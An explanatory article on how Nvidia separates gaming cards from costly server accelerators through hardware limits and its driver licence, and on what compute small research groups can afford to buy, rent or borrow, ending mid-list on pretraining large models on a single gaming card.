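Versioning means selling related products with different features and prices so that buyers who can pay more do so. Sometimes a company makes the cheap version by disabling part of the expensive one. Economists call the result a damaged good, after *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996). In the classic example, retold in the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), IBM introduced a cheap laser printer in 1990 that printed at half the speed of the standard model. PC Magazine found that the two machines were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheap one down.

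Suppose a company makes a card for $300 and has two kinds of customer, 100 gamers and 10 businesses. A gamer would pay up to $700 for the card, with or without the features that only businesses use. A business would pay up to $9,000 for the full card but only $2,000 for one without those features. (All these figures are invented.)

| What the company sells | Gamers pay | Businesses pay | Profit |
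|---|---|---|---|
| Full card at $700 | $700 | $700 | 110 × $400 = $44,000 |
| Full card at $9,000 | Buy nothing | $9,000 | 10 × $8,700 = $87,000 |
| Limited card at $700, full card at $7,700 | $700 | $7,700 | 100 × $400 + 10 × $7,400 = $114,000 |

The company cannot charge $9,000 for the full card in the last row, because a business could instead buy the limited card for $700 and come out $1,300 ahead. The full card's price has to leave the business at least $1,300 ahead too.

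Without a limited card, this company would sell only to businesses, at $9,000 a card, and make a profit of $87,000. Adding a limited card raises its profit by $27,000 and saves each business $1,300. If it priced the limited card at $690 and the full card at $7,690, gamers would gain a little too, and its profit would still be far above $87,000. Deneckere and McAfee showed that selling a damaged version of a product can benefit the seller and every kind of buyer.

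The result changes if there are 1,000 gamers. If the company made a single card, it would sell it to everybody at $700 and earn $404,000. Making two versions would earn it $474,000 without benefiting the gamers. The additional $70,000 would come entirely from the ten businesses, which would pay $7,700 for a card they could have had for $700.

Whether Nvidia's limits on gaming cards help or harm buyers depends on what it would sell without them, which nobody can observe. In 2017 games still brought in more than half of its revenue, so it could plausibly have sold one cheap card to everybody, and the limits probably cost AI companies money. Data centres now bring in far more than games. If Nvidia had to sell a single product today, it might well charge server prices for it, and gamers and students would lose their cheap card.

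McAfee (2007) showed in *Pricing Damaged Goods* that a second version is profitable only if the damage destroys a larger share of the product's value above production cost for the buyers who value it most. If everyone lost the same percentage, a second version would never be worth selling. In the example, gamers keep all of their $400, while businesses keep $1,700 of their $8,700, or about 20%. Ideally, the damage would take nothing from gamers and make the cheap version worth no more to a business than to a gamer. The company could then charge businesses the full $9,000.

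### How FP64 stopped separating the buyers

For a time, slow double-precision (FP64) arithmetic on gaming cards was a nearly ideal way for Nvidia to separate them from server products. The Tesla M2090 had the same cores as the GeForce GTX 580 but was more than three times as fast in FP64. Games barely use FP64, so the limit hardly affected gamers, while scientists whose simulations needed FP64 had good reason to pay for a Tesla.

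This arrangement stopped working for neural networks, which train well in FP32 or lower precision. By 2017 the GeForce GTX 1080 Ti could do 0.355 trillion FP64 calculations per second, while the V100 accelerator could do about 7 trillion, about 20 times as many. In FP32 the two cards were much closer, at roughly 11 trillion and 14 trillion. The V100 had more memory and the new tensor cores, but a company training networks could get a lot of work done on the cheaper card.

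In the worked example, this would mean the business values the limited card at $8,500 instead of $2,000. It could buy that card for $700 and be $7,800 ahead, so the company could charge at most $1,200 for the full card. The bit-tech article *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* (2018) explained that customers had begun filling data centres with GeForce cards, and that Nvidia could not slow down the calculations they needed without also slowing games.

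FP64 speed now depends on the chip's design. The GB202 chip in the RTX 5090 has only two FP64 cores for every 128 ordinary ones, just enough for programs that use FP64 to run correctly. The card does about 1.6 trillion FP64 calculations per second, less than a quarter of the 2017 V100's rate. The RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with the same chip, has the same ratio, so slow FP64 no longer separates these two products. Scientists who need fast FP64 have to buy accelerators with a different chip. In 2022 Nvidia released separate designs for AI and scientific computing (Hopper) and for graphics (Ada Lovelace), which The Register (2022) described as a return to Nvidia's earlier practice.

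### Memory, tensor cores and power

Other differences are clearest where Nvidia has used the same chip in both a gaming card and a professional workstation card. The table uses Nvidia's specifications for the GeForce and RTX PRO lines. Its speed column covers FP16 multiplication with running totals kept in FP32, the mode Nvidia introduced for training.

| Chip | Card | Video memory | Speed, calculations per second | Maximum power |
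|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA102 | GeForce RTX 3090 | 24 GB | 71 trillion | 350 W |
| GA102 | RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 155 trillion | 300 W |
| AD102 | GeForce RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 165 trillion | 450 W |
| AD102 | RTX 6000 Ada | 48 GB | 364 trillion | 300 W |
| GB202 | GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 210 trillion | 575 W |
| GB202 | RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 504 trillion | 600 W |
| GB202 | RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q | 96 GB | 439 trillion | 300 W |

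The professional cards had twice the memory of the gaming cards in the first two generations and have three times as much now. Games seldom need more memory than a gaming card has, but an AI model that does not fit needs extra cards or a slower method. Memory costs Nvidia money, so the smaller amount on gaming cards is not purely a deliberate restriction. Still, the RTX 6000 Ada cost $6,800 and the RTX 4090 $1,599, and the extra 24 GB of memory does not cost $5,200 to make.

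Nvidia also lets owners split an RTX PRO 6000 into as many as four isolated parts with 24 GB of memory each, which is useful in a server with many users. The RTX 5090 does not have this feature.

The speed column depends on how a tensor core does its arithmetic. To produce one number in the output of a layer, the core multiplies pairs of numbers and adds each product to a running total. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs, every product is exactly 1, and the core adds them one at a time in FP16. FP16 cannot store 2,049, and the standard rounding rule rounds it to 2,048, so the total stops there, at half its true value. FP32 can store every whole number up to 4,096, so it avoids the problem. Real products vary in size and sign, and the error is usually much smaller, but it is the reason for multiplying in FP16 and adding in FP32. Nvidia introduced this mode for training with the first tensor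 cores.

The RTX 5090 can do 419 trillion calculations per second when it keeps totals in FP16, but only 209.5 trillion when it keeps them in FP32. The RTX PRO 6000 reaches 503.8 trillion either way. Both cards use the same chip, so Nvidia has chosen to limit the gaming card. It did the same with the RTX 3090 and RTX 4090, so the practice dates back to at least the 2020 generation.

Training on an RTX 5090 still takes less than twice as long, because the figures are theoretical peaks. Both cards also read memory at the same 1,792 GB per second, so the penalty disappears whenever the chip is waiting for data. It matters most for large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic in training.

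Power and cooling make gaming cards awkward in servers even without legal or electronic limits. A server usually has strong fans that push air from front to back through closely packed cards. Most gaming cards have their own fans, which blow much of the heat into the case, where the next card would draw it in. Many are also very thick. A commenter on the hardware site TechPowerUp complained that the RTX 40 series' four-slot cooler left no room for a sound card. Nvidia's own RTX 5090 takes up only two slots, but four of them can draw 2,300 watts, while four Max-Q cards draw 1,200 and have a slightly higher peak FP32 speed. This matters little to gamers, whose PCs normally have one graphics card with plenty of air around it.

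### No fast link between gaming cards

Nvidia first built NVLink, its fast interconnect, for supercomputers. Counting both directions, NVLink carries 900 GB per second on the H100, compared with about 64 over the PCIe slot that an RTX 4090 uses. Nvidia added NVLink to a few gaming cards in 2018, which Tom's Hardware's *Gigabyte's RTX 4090 has Traces of NVLink* found surprising. The RTX 30 series was the last gaming series to have it.

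Jensen Huang gave three reasons for leaving NVLink out of the RTX 40 series, according to TechPowerUp's *Jensen Confirms* (2022). He said that Nvidia needed the chip's connections for something else, that it wanted the space for AI circuits, and that the new PCIe Gen 5 was fast enough for cards to exchange data. The last reason was wrong, as Nvidia told TechPowerUp that the new cards did not support PCIe Gen 5 and that Gen 4 was plenty for graphics.

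Another reader suspected that Nvidia wanted to push professionals towards more expensive cards, because two RTX 3090s joined by NVLink had offered 48 GB in total and getting that much now meant buying an RTX 6000. But the RTX 6000 Ada has no NVLink either, which supports Huang's claim that the decision to drop NVLink was about the chip. Users can also still split a model across two RTX 4090s over PCIe, though more slowly.

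The evidence of deliberate separation is stronger for direct transfers, in which one card reads another's memory over PCIe. The RTX 6000 Ada can do this and the RTX 4090 cannot, although they share a chip. Data moving between two RTX 4090s has to pass through the PC's main memory. The two GTX 580s that trained AlexNet could read each other's memory directly, so the 2022 gaming card lacked a feature that the 2010 one had. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Confirms GeForce Cards Lack P2P Support*, there was no good technical reason for the difference. The article's explanation was that the $1,599 RTX 4090 could beat the $6,800 RTX 6000 Ada at professional work, and slowing it down would have helped Nvidia's competitors, so Nvidia had to withhold features instead.

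### The data-centre clause

At the end of 2017 Nvidia added a clause to the licence for the software for GeForce and Titan cards. Under this clause, the software was "not licensed for datacenter deployment", except for blockchain processing, the calculations behind cryptocurrencies. Titan was Nvidia's line of very expensive cards for enthusiasts, one step above GeForce.

The clause applies only to the driver. A buyer owns the card and can put it anywhere, but the card is of little use without the driver, which Nvidia licenses rather than sells.

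Sakura Internet, a Japanese hosting company, was the first company affected. On 21 December it announced that Nvidia had written to it about a service that rented out servers with four Titan X cards each. In a machine translation published by TechPowerUp (2017), Sakura said that Nvidia believed downloading the new driver onto these servers infringed its copyright. Nvidia wanted Sakura to stop providing the service to customers who had downloaded the driver since 7 December. Sakura took legal advice and stopped accepting new orders for the Titan X servers, but kept renting out machines with Tesla V100, P100 and P40 accelerators.

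Sakura gave 30 November as the date of the new wording. The Register, reporting in early January, had a saved copy of the licence from 31 December without the clause, so Nvidia may have updated its web pages at different times.

The Register's article *Nvidia* listed a GTX 1080 Ti at $699, a V100 at more than $9,000, and a DGX-1, Nvidia's ready-made server with eight V100s, at about $150,000. A buyer could get nearly thirteen GTX 1080 Tis for the price of one V100, or more than two hundred for the price of a DGX-1, though the DGX-1's price also included the computer.

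Nvidia told The Register it wanted to discourage "misuse" of cards it had never designed for data centres, where servers sit in stacked racks and run around the clock. Tesla products came with a three-year warranty that covered this use, technical support for businesses, and a promise to keep the same part on sale for longer. Nvidia also said it did not intend to prohibit non-commercial use, or research that did not operate "at data center scale".

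A senior technician at an academic medical research centre, who had alerted The Register to the change, was not reassured. The technician said that much of the centre's data did not need the FP64 of a Tesla card, and that most institutes would accept losing the warranty if they put a consumer card in a server. The technician called exposing researchers to legal threats "frankly disgusting".

The licence does not define a data centre. Nvidia's spokesperson said that there were many types, but that they were typically larger installations, often with several servers in a rack, that gave many users access to GPUs at all hours. Stanford's cluster of 64 gaming cards in 16 servers would have come close to that description, as would many university clusters. The clause contained no exception for research, so the operators of these clusters had to rely on Nvidia's stated intentions. One guess, in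 a post on the forum of Lambda, a company that sells GPU computers, was that a small rack in an office would be acceptable and a warehouse full of servers would not (*NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban*). The post also said that drivers released before the change should still be safe to use. This helped only owners of existing cards, since new cards need new drivers.

### What the blockchain exception shows

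Nvidia's technical reasons were real. Gaming cards run hot when packed together, they lacked error-correcting memory, and a company that relies on them around the clock may expect support that Nvidia never offered with them.

But cryptocurrency miners also ran gaming cards day and night, in large numbers and often in poor conditions, and the licence allowed them to do so in data centres. One possible defence of this exception is that a miner loses little when a card fails, while a failure in a company's server may ruin days of work. Even so, the customer bears that risk, and the technician's point about warranties suggests that many were willing to accept it.

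The exception makes more sense as versioning. Miners had no use for a V100 at $9,000, because the coins they produced would not have paid for it, so forbidding GeForce cards would have lost sales without gaining any. AI companies would pay for a V100 if they had to. Morris (2018), in *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers*, suggested that Nvidia was content to take short-term sales from a market many people thought was a bubble, and had more reason to build up lasting demand for expensive chips in AI. (By 2021 mining was using up so many gaming cards that Nvidia limited it on new ones.)

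### The licence in 2026

Nvidia's current driver licence, dated 25 February 2025, still bans data-centre deployment of GeForce and Titan software and no longer has the exception for blockchain. It allows the software to be used only with cards that the user owns. A separate clause forbids commercial hosting with the software, which covers companies that rent out GeForce cards by the hour. Users also may not bypass technical limits. The licence still does not define a data centre. In July 2026 Nvidia's Singapore website still had an older licence with the blockchain exception.

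The current terms are a little clearer for universities than those of 2017. An academic institution may let its students and staff use the software over its own secure network, which seems to allow a shared machine like the one Nathan George built at Regis University. The terms probably do not allow a university to put hundreds of gaming cards in a data centre, because users must still follow the rest of the licence.

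Sakura remains the best-documented case of enforcement. Nvidia said in 2018 that it would handle unlicensed uses case by case and work with the customer to find a solution. A start-up founder later asked on Nvidia's developer forum whether their company could rent out GeForce cards, and named two companies, LeaderGPU and iRender, that already did so openly. The founder said LeaderGPU belonged to Inception, Nvidia's programme for start-ups. The reply in the thread, *GeForce Software Licence*, stated that Nvidia did not allow GeForce cards in data centres except for blockchain, and that customers who used them there were violating the licence. It did not explain why the two companies were still in business.

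Loose enforcement may suit Nvidia well enough. The large companies that buy the most accelerators have strong reasons to comply, because their lawyers read licences and they depend on Nvidia for support and supply. Taking action against every small firm with a rack of gaming cards would cost money and damage goodwill, and many of those firms could not afford a V100 anyway.

### Keeping businesses out without losing students

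Gaming cards mattered to Nvidia's AI business because they can lead to future server sales. A student with a GeForce may later work for a company that buys accelerators. McAfee's model leaves this out because it assumes that each customer buys once, and that the cheap version can only take sales away from the expensive one.

In the earlier example, suppose the company cuts the limited card's memory, so that the card is worth $1,500 to a business instead of $2,000. The price of the full card can then rise by $500, which brings in $5,000 from the ten businesses. But if the smaller memory discourages just one student who would have brought in another business customer, the company loses at least $7,400. The company would therefore cut the memory only if it looked at this year's sales and ignored future customers.

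Some of Nvidia's limits handle this problem much better than others.

| Limit | Business with a rack of gaming cards | Student with one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| Slow FP64 | No real effect on neural networks | No real effect on neural networks |
| Ban on data-centre use | Legal risk | No effect at home |
| No NVLink or direct transfers | Slower training across several cards | No effect |
| Half-speed tensor mode | Slower training | Slower training |
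| Less memory | Fewer models fit on each card | Fewer models fit, and there may be no second card |

The data-centre clause is the most precisely targeted of these measures, because it raises the cost of using gaming cards for businesses without making a student's card any less useful. Removing NVLink doesn't affect people with a single card, but it hurts small laboratories that want to use two cards together, as Krizhevsky did. Limited memory is the least targeted measure, because it restricts beginners as well as businesses, and it matters more as models grow.

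Nvidia can impose these restrictions only while its customers have no better alternative. A company that disliked the 2017 clause could have bought Radeon cards, as TechPowerUp pointed out at the time, but it would have had to give up CUDA and cuDNN when AMD's equivalents were still immature. Researchers had learned on cheap GeForce cards and published code written for them, which made switching harder. The unrestricted gaming cards of the early years therefore helped create the customers whom Nvidia could later charge $9,000 for an accelerator.

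## The terms on which small laboratories can buy or rent server accelerators

A laboratory that outgrows gaming cards can move up to server accelerators, which have more memory and faster links. But accelerators cost far more, and Nvidia sells its fastest ones only in sets that a professor with a few students and a small grant would struggle to pay for, power or fully use.

### One card, eight GPUs or a rack of 72

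Some accelerators are single PCIe cards, which fit the same kind of slot as a gaming card. Most have no fans and rely on a server's fans for cooling. Nvidia makes its fastest accelerators as modules and mounts eight on one board. NVLink carries 1,800 GB per second to and from each B200 on such a board, compared with about 128 GB per second over a PCIe Gen 5 slot. Nvidia does not make the B200 as a PCIe card, so a customer who wants one has to buy eight. The NVL72 uses NVLink to join 72 GPUs in one cabinet, so they can work on a single model almost as if they were one GPU.

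Nvidia rarely publishes prices, so the table gives rough figures from resellers and analysts in 2024 and 2025. This year's shortage of memory chips has probably raised prices.

| Unit | Example | Rough price | Maximum power | Cooling and space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single PCIe card | H200 NVL | $30,000 | 0.6 kW | Server fans, two slots |
| Eight-GPU server | DGX B200 | $500,000 | 14.3 kW | Air-conditioned machine room, a quarter of a rack, 142 kg |
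| 72-GPU rack | GB200 NVL72 | $3 million | About 120 kW | Liquid cooling, a whole rack, about 1.4 tonnes |

An ordinary American office circuit supplies about 1.8 kW, so an eight-GPU server needs the power of eight such circuits. It turns nearly all of that power into heat, as much as nine or ten portable heaters produce, and its fans are too loud for an office. The NVL72 produces too much heat in one cabinet for air cooling, so the building must be able to pipe liquid to it. Few universities designed their machine rooms for liquid cooling.

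The entry price of server accelerators has risen, though the chips have become better value. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) studies the best Nvidia accelerator of each year from 2007 to 2025. Launch prices rose 22.7% a year, and maximum power went from 171 W for the first Tesla card to 1,100 W for the B300. FP16 speed rose 68.7% a year, so each dollar bought about 37% more calculation than the year before. Memory per dollar grew by only 5.8% a year, which helps little when a group's main problem is that its models do not fit in memory. The price and power of a single B300 are estimates based on figures for the eight-GPU version.

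### A group with $20,000 a year

At the prices Nathan George found in 2020, a group with $20,000 a year to spend on hardware could build two machines with four gaming cards each in its first year and have about $4,300 left. It could also start with one card and add others as students arrive. If a card fails or a project ends, the group loses little money.

The same group cannot buy an eight-GPU server in this way. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) puts the price of one Blackwell GPU at $30,000 to $40,000. Eight would cost at least $240,000, or twelve years of the group's budget, and a complete server at $500,000 would take twenty-five years. If top prices kept rising at 22.7% a year, the cheapest set of eight would cost $54,000 more after the first year, by which time the group would have saved $20,000. Most grants also have an end date, so a group usually can't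 save for that long.

One option for small laboratories is to buy older hardware. In July 2026 Compute Exchange opened a market for used H100s and A100s (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026). The PCIe versions are the easiest for a small group to use, because a module from an eight-GPU board works only in a matching server.

Sharing is the more common solution. Twenty-five groups with $20,000 each could buy the $500,000 server in one year. Each group's share would average about a third of a GPU, or the whole machine for two weeks a year. The groups would also need somewhere to put the server, someone to run it and rules about whose work goes first.

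### Ordering a server and running it

A researcher can often buy a gaming card with a university payment card in an afternoon. US federal grant rules let universities make purchases below a limit of at least $10,000 without competing quotes. A server costs far more, so many universities have to compare bids or run a formal tender, which can take months, and suppliers' quotes may expire in the meantime.

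A small laboratory's order waits in the same queue as much larger ones. A cloud company that plans to buy tens of thousands of accelerators can commit years ahead, and a supplier has good reason to serve it before a chemistry department that wants eight. Even well-funded companies struggle to get chips. In Futurum's *Chip Supply Is the Greatest Barrier to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), a survey of decision-makers at organisations that run data centres, 26% named the supply of GPUs as their biggest constraint and 23% named power and cooling.

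Memory chips, which every server needs, are scarce too. The University of British Columbia's research computing office, UBC ARC, has invited its researchers affected by the supply problems to ask for help, whatever the size of their need. It also pointed them to a forecast that the shortage would last through 2027. A late delivery can use up a good part of a doctoral student's three-year project.

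A laboratory that buys a server must also maintain it. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) lists engineering skill alongside money as a cause of the compute gap between universities and companies. Large clusters need dedicated staff who understand parallel computing and can deal with hardware failures during a run. Doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams, and few have such an engineer. Gaming cards also break, but a student can usually replace one.

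### Renting by the hour

Renting removes the problems of space, power and repairs, and lets a group use eight GPUs for just a week. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives the rates that the rental firm Massed Compute listed on 8 October 2026. The prices for the two Blackwell accelerators in the table below are for 28 November and come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

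| GPU | Price per GPU-hour | One GPU, running nonstop on $20,000 | Eight GPUs, running nonstop on $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $1.35 | 617 days | 77 days |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $2.19 | 381 days | 48 days |
| H100 | $2.73 | 305 days | 38 days |
| H200 | $3.62 | 230 days | 29 days |
| B200 | $9.52 | 88 days | 11 days |
| B300 | $10.85 | 77 days | 10 days |

These sums leave out storage and the hours students lose to mistakes. Prices also vary from firm to firm. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that customers were paying specialist rental firms $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

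Whether renting is cheaper depends on how much a group uses the hardware. For the RTX 5090's launch price of $1,999, a group could rent an RTX PRO 6000, which has the same chip and three times the memory, for about 38 days of continuous use. A student who trains models every night would use that many hours within a few months. Renting is cheaper for someone who needs a big GPU for one week a year.

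GPU rents rose for most of 2026. Scott (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal that Nebius, a large rental firm, was raising its hourly rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% from 1 October. Rents for the B200 rose most for customers who could not commit to a long contract. Between May and November, its price rose 28% without a contract, 22% on a 12-month contract and 14% on a 24-month one, according to figures from the data firm Silicon Data in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*.

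The market may have begun to turn in late autumn. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. In the week to 28 November, the price of the B300 fell 5.7%, but the prices of the B200, H100 and H200 rose.

Minimum commitments can matter more than the hourly price. Aran Khanna, who runs a company that insures customers against unused cloud contracts, told an interviewer that getting a B300 meant signing for two years, paying a minimum and putting down 25% to 30% in advance (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). This claim suits his business. At the late-November price, one B300 would cost about $190,000 over two years, so a 25% advance would be $47,500. Long contracts are usually cheaper by the hour, but even at half the price the advance would exceed the $20,000 group's budget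 for a year.

Other firms ask for much less. Massed Compute offers GPUs up to the B300 with a one-hour minimum and no contract (*Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand*). A small group can therefore rent without a commitment, but it has no guarantee that a GPU will be available. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a September review of 77 GPU rental firms, reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero" and that Nebius could charge well-funded AI start-ups "seller's prices". University groups compete with those start-ups for the same machines.

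### Why grants favour machines over rent

Research universities in the United States add a charge, often above 50%, to most of what their researchers spend from federal grants, to cover overheads such as buildings and administration. Equipment is exempt, but universities have generally treated cloud computing as a service and applied the charge to it. With a 55% charge, a $20,000 server uses $20,000 of the grant, while the same amount of cloud time uses $31,000. Some universities have waived the charge for cloud computing to remove this difference.

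The exemption doesn't cover gaming cards bought singly. It applies to equipment, meaning items above a set price, which was $5,000 for many years and rose to $10,000 in 2024. A $2,000 card therefore counts as supplies and incurs the overhead charge, but a complete machine with several cards can cost enough to be exempt.

Buying equipment also suits grant funding, because the price is fixed, the purchase appears once in the accounts, and students can keep using the equipment after the grant ends. A cloud bill varies with use each month, and a job left running by mistake can use up a budget over a weekend. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

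### Queues on shared clusters

Most universities that own accelerators share them through a cluster, with a job queue like the one George set up for his students. Sheinberg and colleagues monitored a university cluster with more than 300 A100s for ten days in autumn 2024. 150 people from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs, 95% of them for a single GPU. The median wait was nearly two hours for a job on one GPU and two days for a job on several.

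On a shared cluster, a student whose program crashes after a minute has to queue again. Finding five mistakes in a program that uses several GPUs could take ten days of waiting, though many clusters reserve a few GPUs for short tests. With their own gaming card, the student can restart at once, which may make up for the card's lower speed while the code still has many errors.

Jobs on the same cluster used only 29% of its GPUs' processing capacity and 16% of their memory, because each job reserved a whole GPU even if it needed only a small part of one. Half of the jobs kept less than 5% of the GPU's processing blocks active on average, and a third ran until they hit their time limit. Sheinberg and colleagues concluded that better scheduling and letting jobs share a GPU could recover much of the unused capacity, so universities could shorten some queues without buying anything.

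*How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026) found that jobs requesting few processor cores also had shorter waits on Jean Zay, one of France's national supercomputers. Most of the long waits there came from users who submitted many jobs in a burst.

Some researchers work at institutions that have no computing cluster. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found clusters at 55 of 64 universities but at only 8 of 38 universities of applied sciences, which concentrate on practical degrees. Of the 87 clusters, ten were open only to particular research groups, twelve required a peer-reviewed proposal, and nine gave access on a simple request. One regional network, bwHPC, lets several institutions share machines, including some universities of applied sciences.

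*Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) describes institutions that give priority on shared machines to researchers who contribute funds. The contributions help pay for the hardware, but researchers in poorly funded subjects get lower priority.

### Who has the GPUs

*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large survey of this inequality among natural language processing researchers, conducted in July 2021. Of the 312 respondents, 229 said how many GPUs they could use, and 62% of those had fewer than eight. Fifteen people had more than 100 each and together had access to about 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. In the previous year, 57.4% of participants had been unable to run an important experiment because they lacked computing power.

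In the survey, students had the fewest GPUs and people at large companies the most, but a handful of very well-equipped researchers accounted for most of that difference. Researchers at small companies had few GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments, perhaps because they had chosen problems that fitted their hardware. The participants volunteered and estimated their own numbers, so the percentages are approximate.

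Besiroglu and colleagues ranked 650 notable models by the computation used to train them, relative to other models of the same period. Academic laboratories built about 65% of the top quarter in the early 2010s, when a few gaming cards were enough to train AlexNet, and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

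They also examined 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that teams with industry members used hardware five times as powerful as that of other teams. Money was one cause, and another was that companies such as Google and Microsoft own data centres their researchers can use cheaply. But academics also choose a wider range of topics, many of which don't need large machines. Their falling share of the biggest models therefore partly reflects different interests.

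More recent studies show that most published research still runs on a few GPUs. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median of four GPUs per paper among those accepted at eight conferences from 2022 to 2024. Of 140 authors whose answers the researchers could compare with their papers, 65 had used more GPUs than they reported. The counts cluster at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which Hao and colleagues attribute to the quantities in which laboratories buy GPUs.

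Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, analysed 13,921 papers from three language-research conferences between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, only 11.7% of the papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more. The median paper that year reported hardware with a peak speed of 1,248 trillion FP16 calculations per second, equal to four A100s, up from about 91 trillion in 2020.

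Chen and colleagues also compared GPU power with citations in the papers from 2020 to 2023. The best-equipped fifth had 84% to 90% of the reported GPU power but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Using ten times as much GPU power was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. This is encouraging for small groups, but the data cover only published work and so leave out experiments that nobody could afford to run.

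### Public computing time

Governments lend computing time to researchers who cannot buy it. The National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme gives American researchers time on university supercomputers. It quickly approves small requests for a first project and puts large ones through competitive review. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions. A newer programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), supported about 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years of its pilot.

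Both programmes reach every state, but large universities get most of the computing time. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, those with the most research activity, made up about 71% of users of the national machines and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These figures predate the NAIRR pilot, so they don't show whether it has shared time more evenly. The pilot's scale limits what it could change. Its 900 teams amount to about one new team a day for the whole country, and even if each had come from a different institution, more than half of the institutions ACCESS has served would have had no team.

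Applying also takes time, and people at small institutions have less of it. Allen and Taufer point out that a researcher without administrative support has to write the proposal, plan the budget and handle the reporting on top of research and teaching. Wealthier universities employ staff for much of this, so they win more awards, which pay for more support.

Public machines can support very large projects when researchers apply for computing time together. In 2022 BigScience, an international collaboration of hundreds of researchers, trained a language model with 176 billion parameters on 384 A100s at Jean Zay, using more time than most small groups could have won alone.

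In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre under the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run NAIRR permanently. The centre is still working out how the programme will operate, and the current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. A group that starts a three-year project now cannot know how much computing time it can borrow in the last year.

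## What a gaming card can run and train as models grow

Many small groups cannot afford eight server accelerators and don't want to wait two days in a queue to borrow some, so they use the gaming cards they own. Memory is the main limit on what these cards can do. In 2012, AlexNet, with 60 million parameters, already needed two GeForce cards. Language models have since grown to billions of parameters, and a few to a trillion, while the memory of a top gaming card has risen from 3 GB to 32 GB.

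### Memory for running and for pretraining

A card runs a model fastest when all the parameters fit in video memory. Each parameter takes two bytes in FP16 and half a byte in four bits, so a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB in FP16 and 3.5 GB in four bits. The text the model is working on also needs some memory, and longer text needs more.

Pretraining needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues derived this figure in *ZeRO* (2019) for Adam, a popular method of adjusting parameters during training. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's recent corrections and another of their squares, and uses the two to decide how far to move the parameter.

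| What the card stores for each parameter | Format | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the parameter | FP16 | 2 |
| Latest correction | FP16 | 2 |
| Main copy of the parameter | FP32 | 4 |
| Running average of corrections | FP32 | 4 |
| Running average of squared corrections | FP32 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **16** |

The next table applies these figures to models of four sizes. The number in brackets is how many 32 GB RTX 5090s would have enough combined memory.

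| Parameters | Running in FP16 | Running in four bits | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 4 GB (1) | 1 GB (1) | 32 GB (1, completely full) |
| 7 billion | 14 GB (1) | 3.5 GB (1) | 112 GB (4) |
| 30 billion | 60 GB (2) | 15 GB (1) | 480 GB (15) |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB (63) | 500 GB (16) | 16,000 GB (500) |

A single RTX 5090 can run a 30-billion-parameter model in four bits, but it cannot pretrain a 2-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way. At 16 bytes per parameter, the smaller model would fill the card's memory and leave no room for working data. This data is mostly layer outputs saved for the backward pass, and it can take more memory than everything else. For GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues counted 24 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, plus about 60 GB of working data for batches of 32 passages of about a thousand tokens each.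 Saving only some of the layer outputs and recalculating the others cut the 60 GB to about 8 GB but required a third more calculation.

Storing weights in four bits does not work for ordinary pretraining, because rounding would erase the small change made in each step, as it did on the 24-bit Radeon in 2005.

A model also runs more slowly when it does not fit in video memory. For most models, the card has to read every parameter once to generate each token. An RTX 5090 can read a 30-billion-parameter model, stored at four bits per parameter (15 GB), from its video memory about 120 times a second, so it can generate at most about 120 tokens a second. If the model were in the PC's main memory and reached the card over PCIe at 64 GB per second, the limit would be about four tokens a second. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which raises the limit, but the computer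 still has to store all of them.

### Pretraining a model that does not fit

Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, described software that pretrains a 7-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card with 16 GB of memory. By the 16-byte rule this takes 112 GB. Their software gets round the rule in four ways:

1. It stores the main parameters and Adam's averages in 16 bits instead of 32. To stop small changes from vanishing, it rounds at random. A change one-tenth the size of the smallest step that the format can record has a one-in-ten chance of counting as a full step, so the total comes out right on average.
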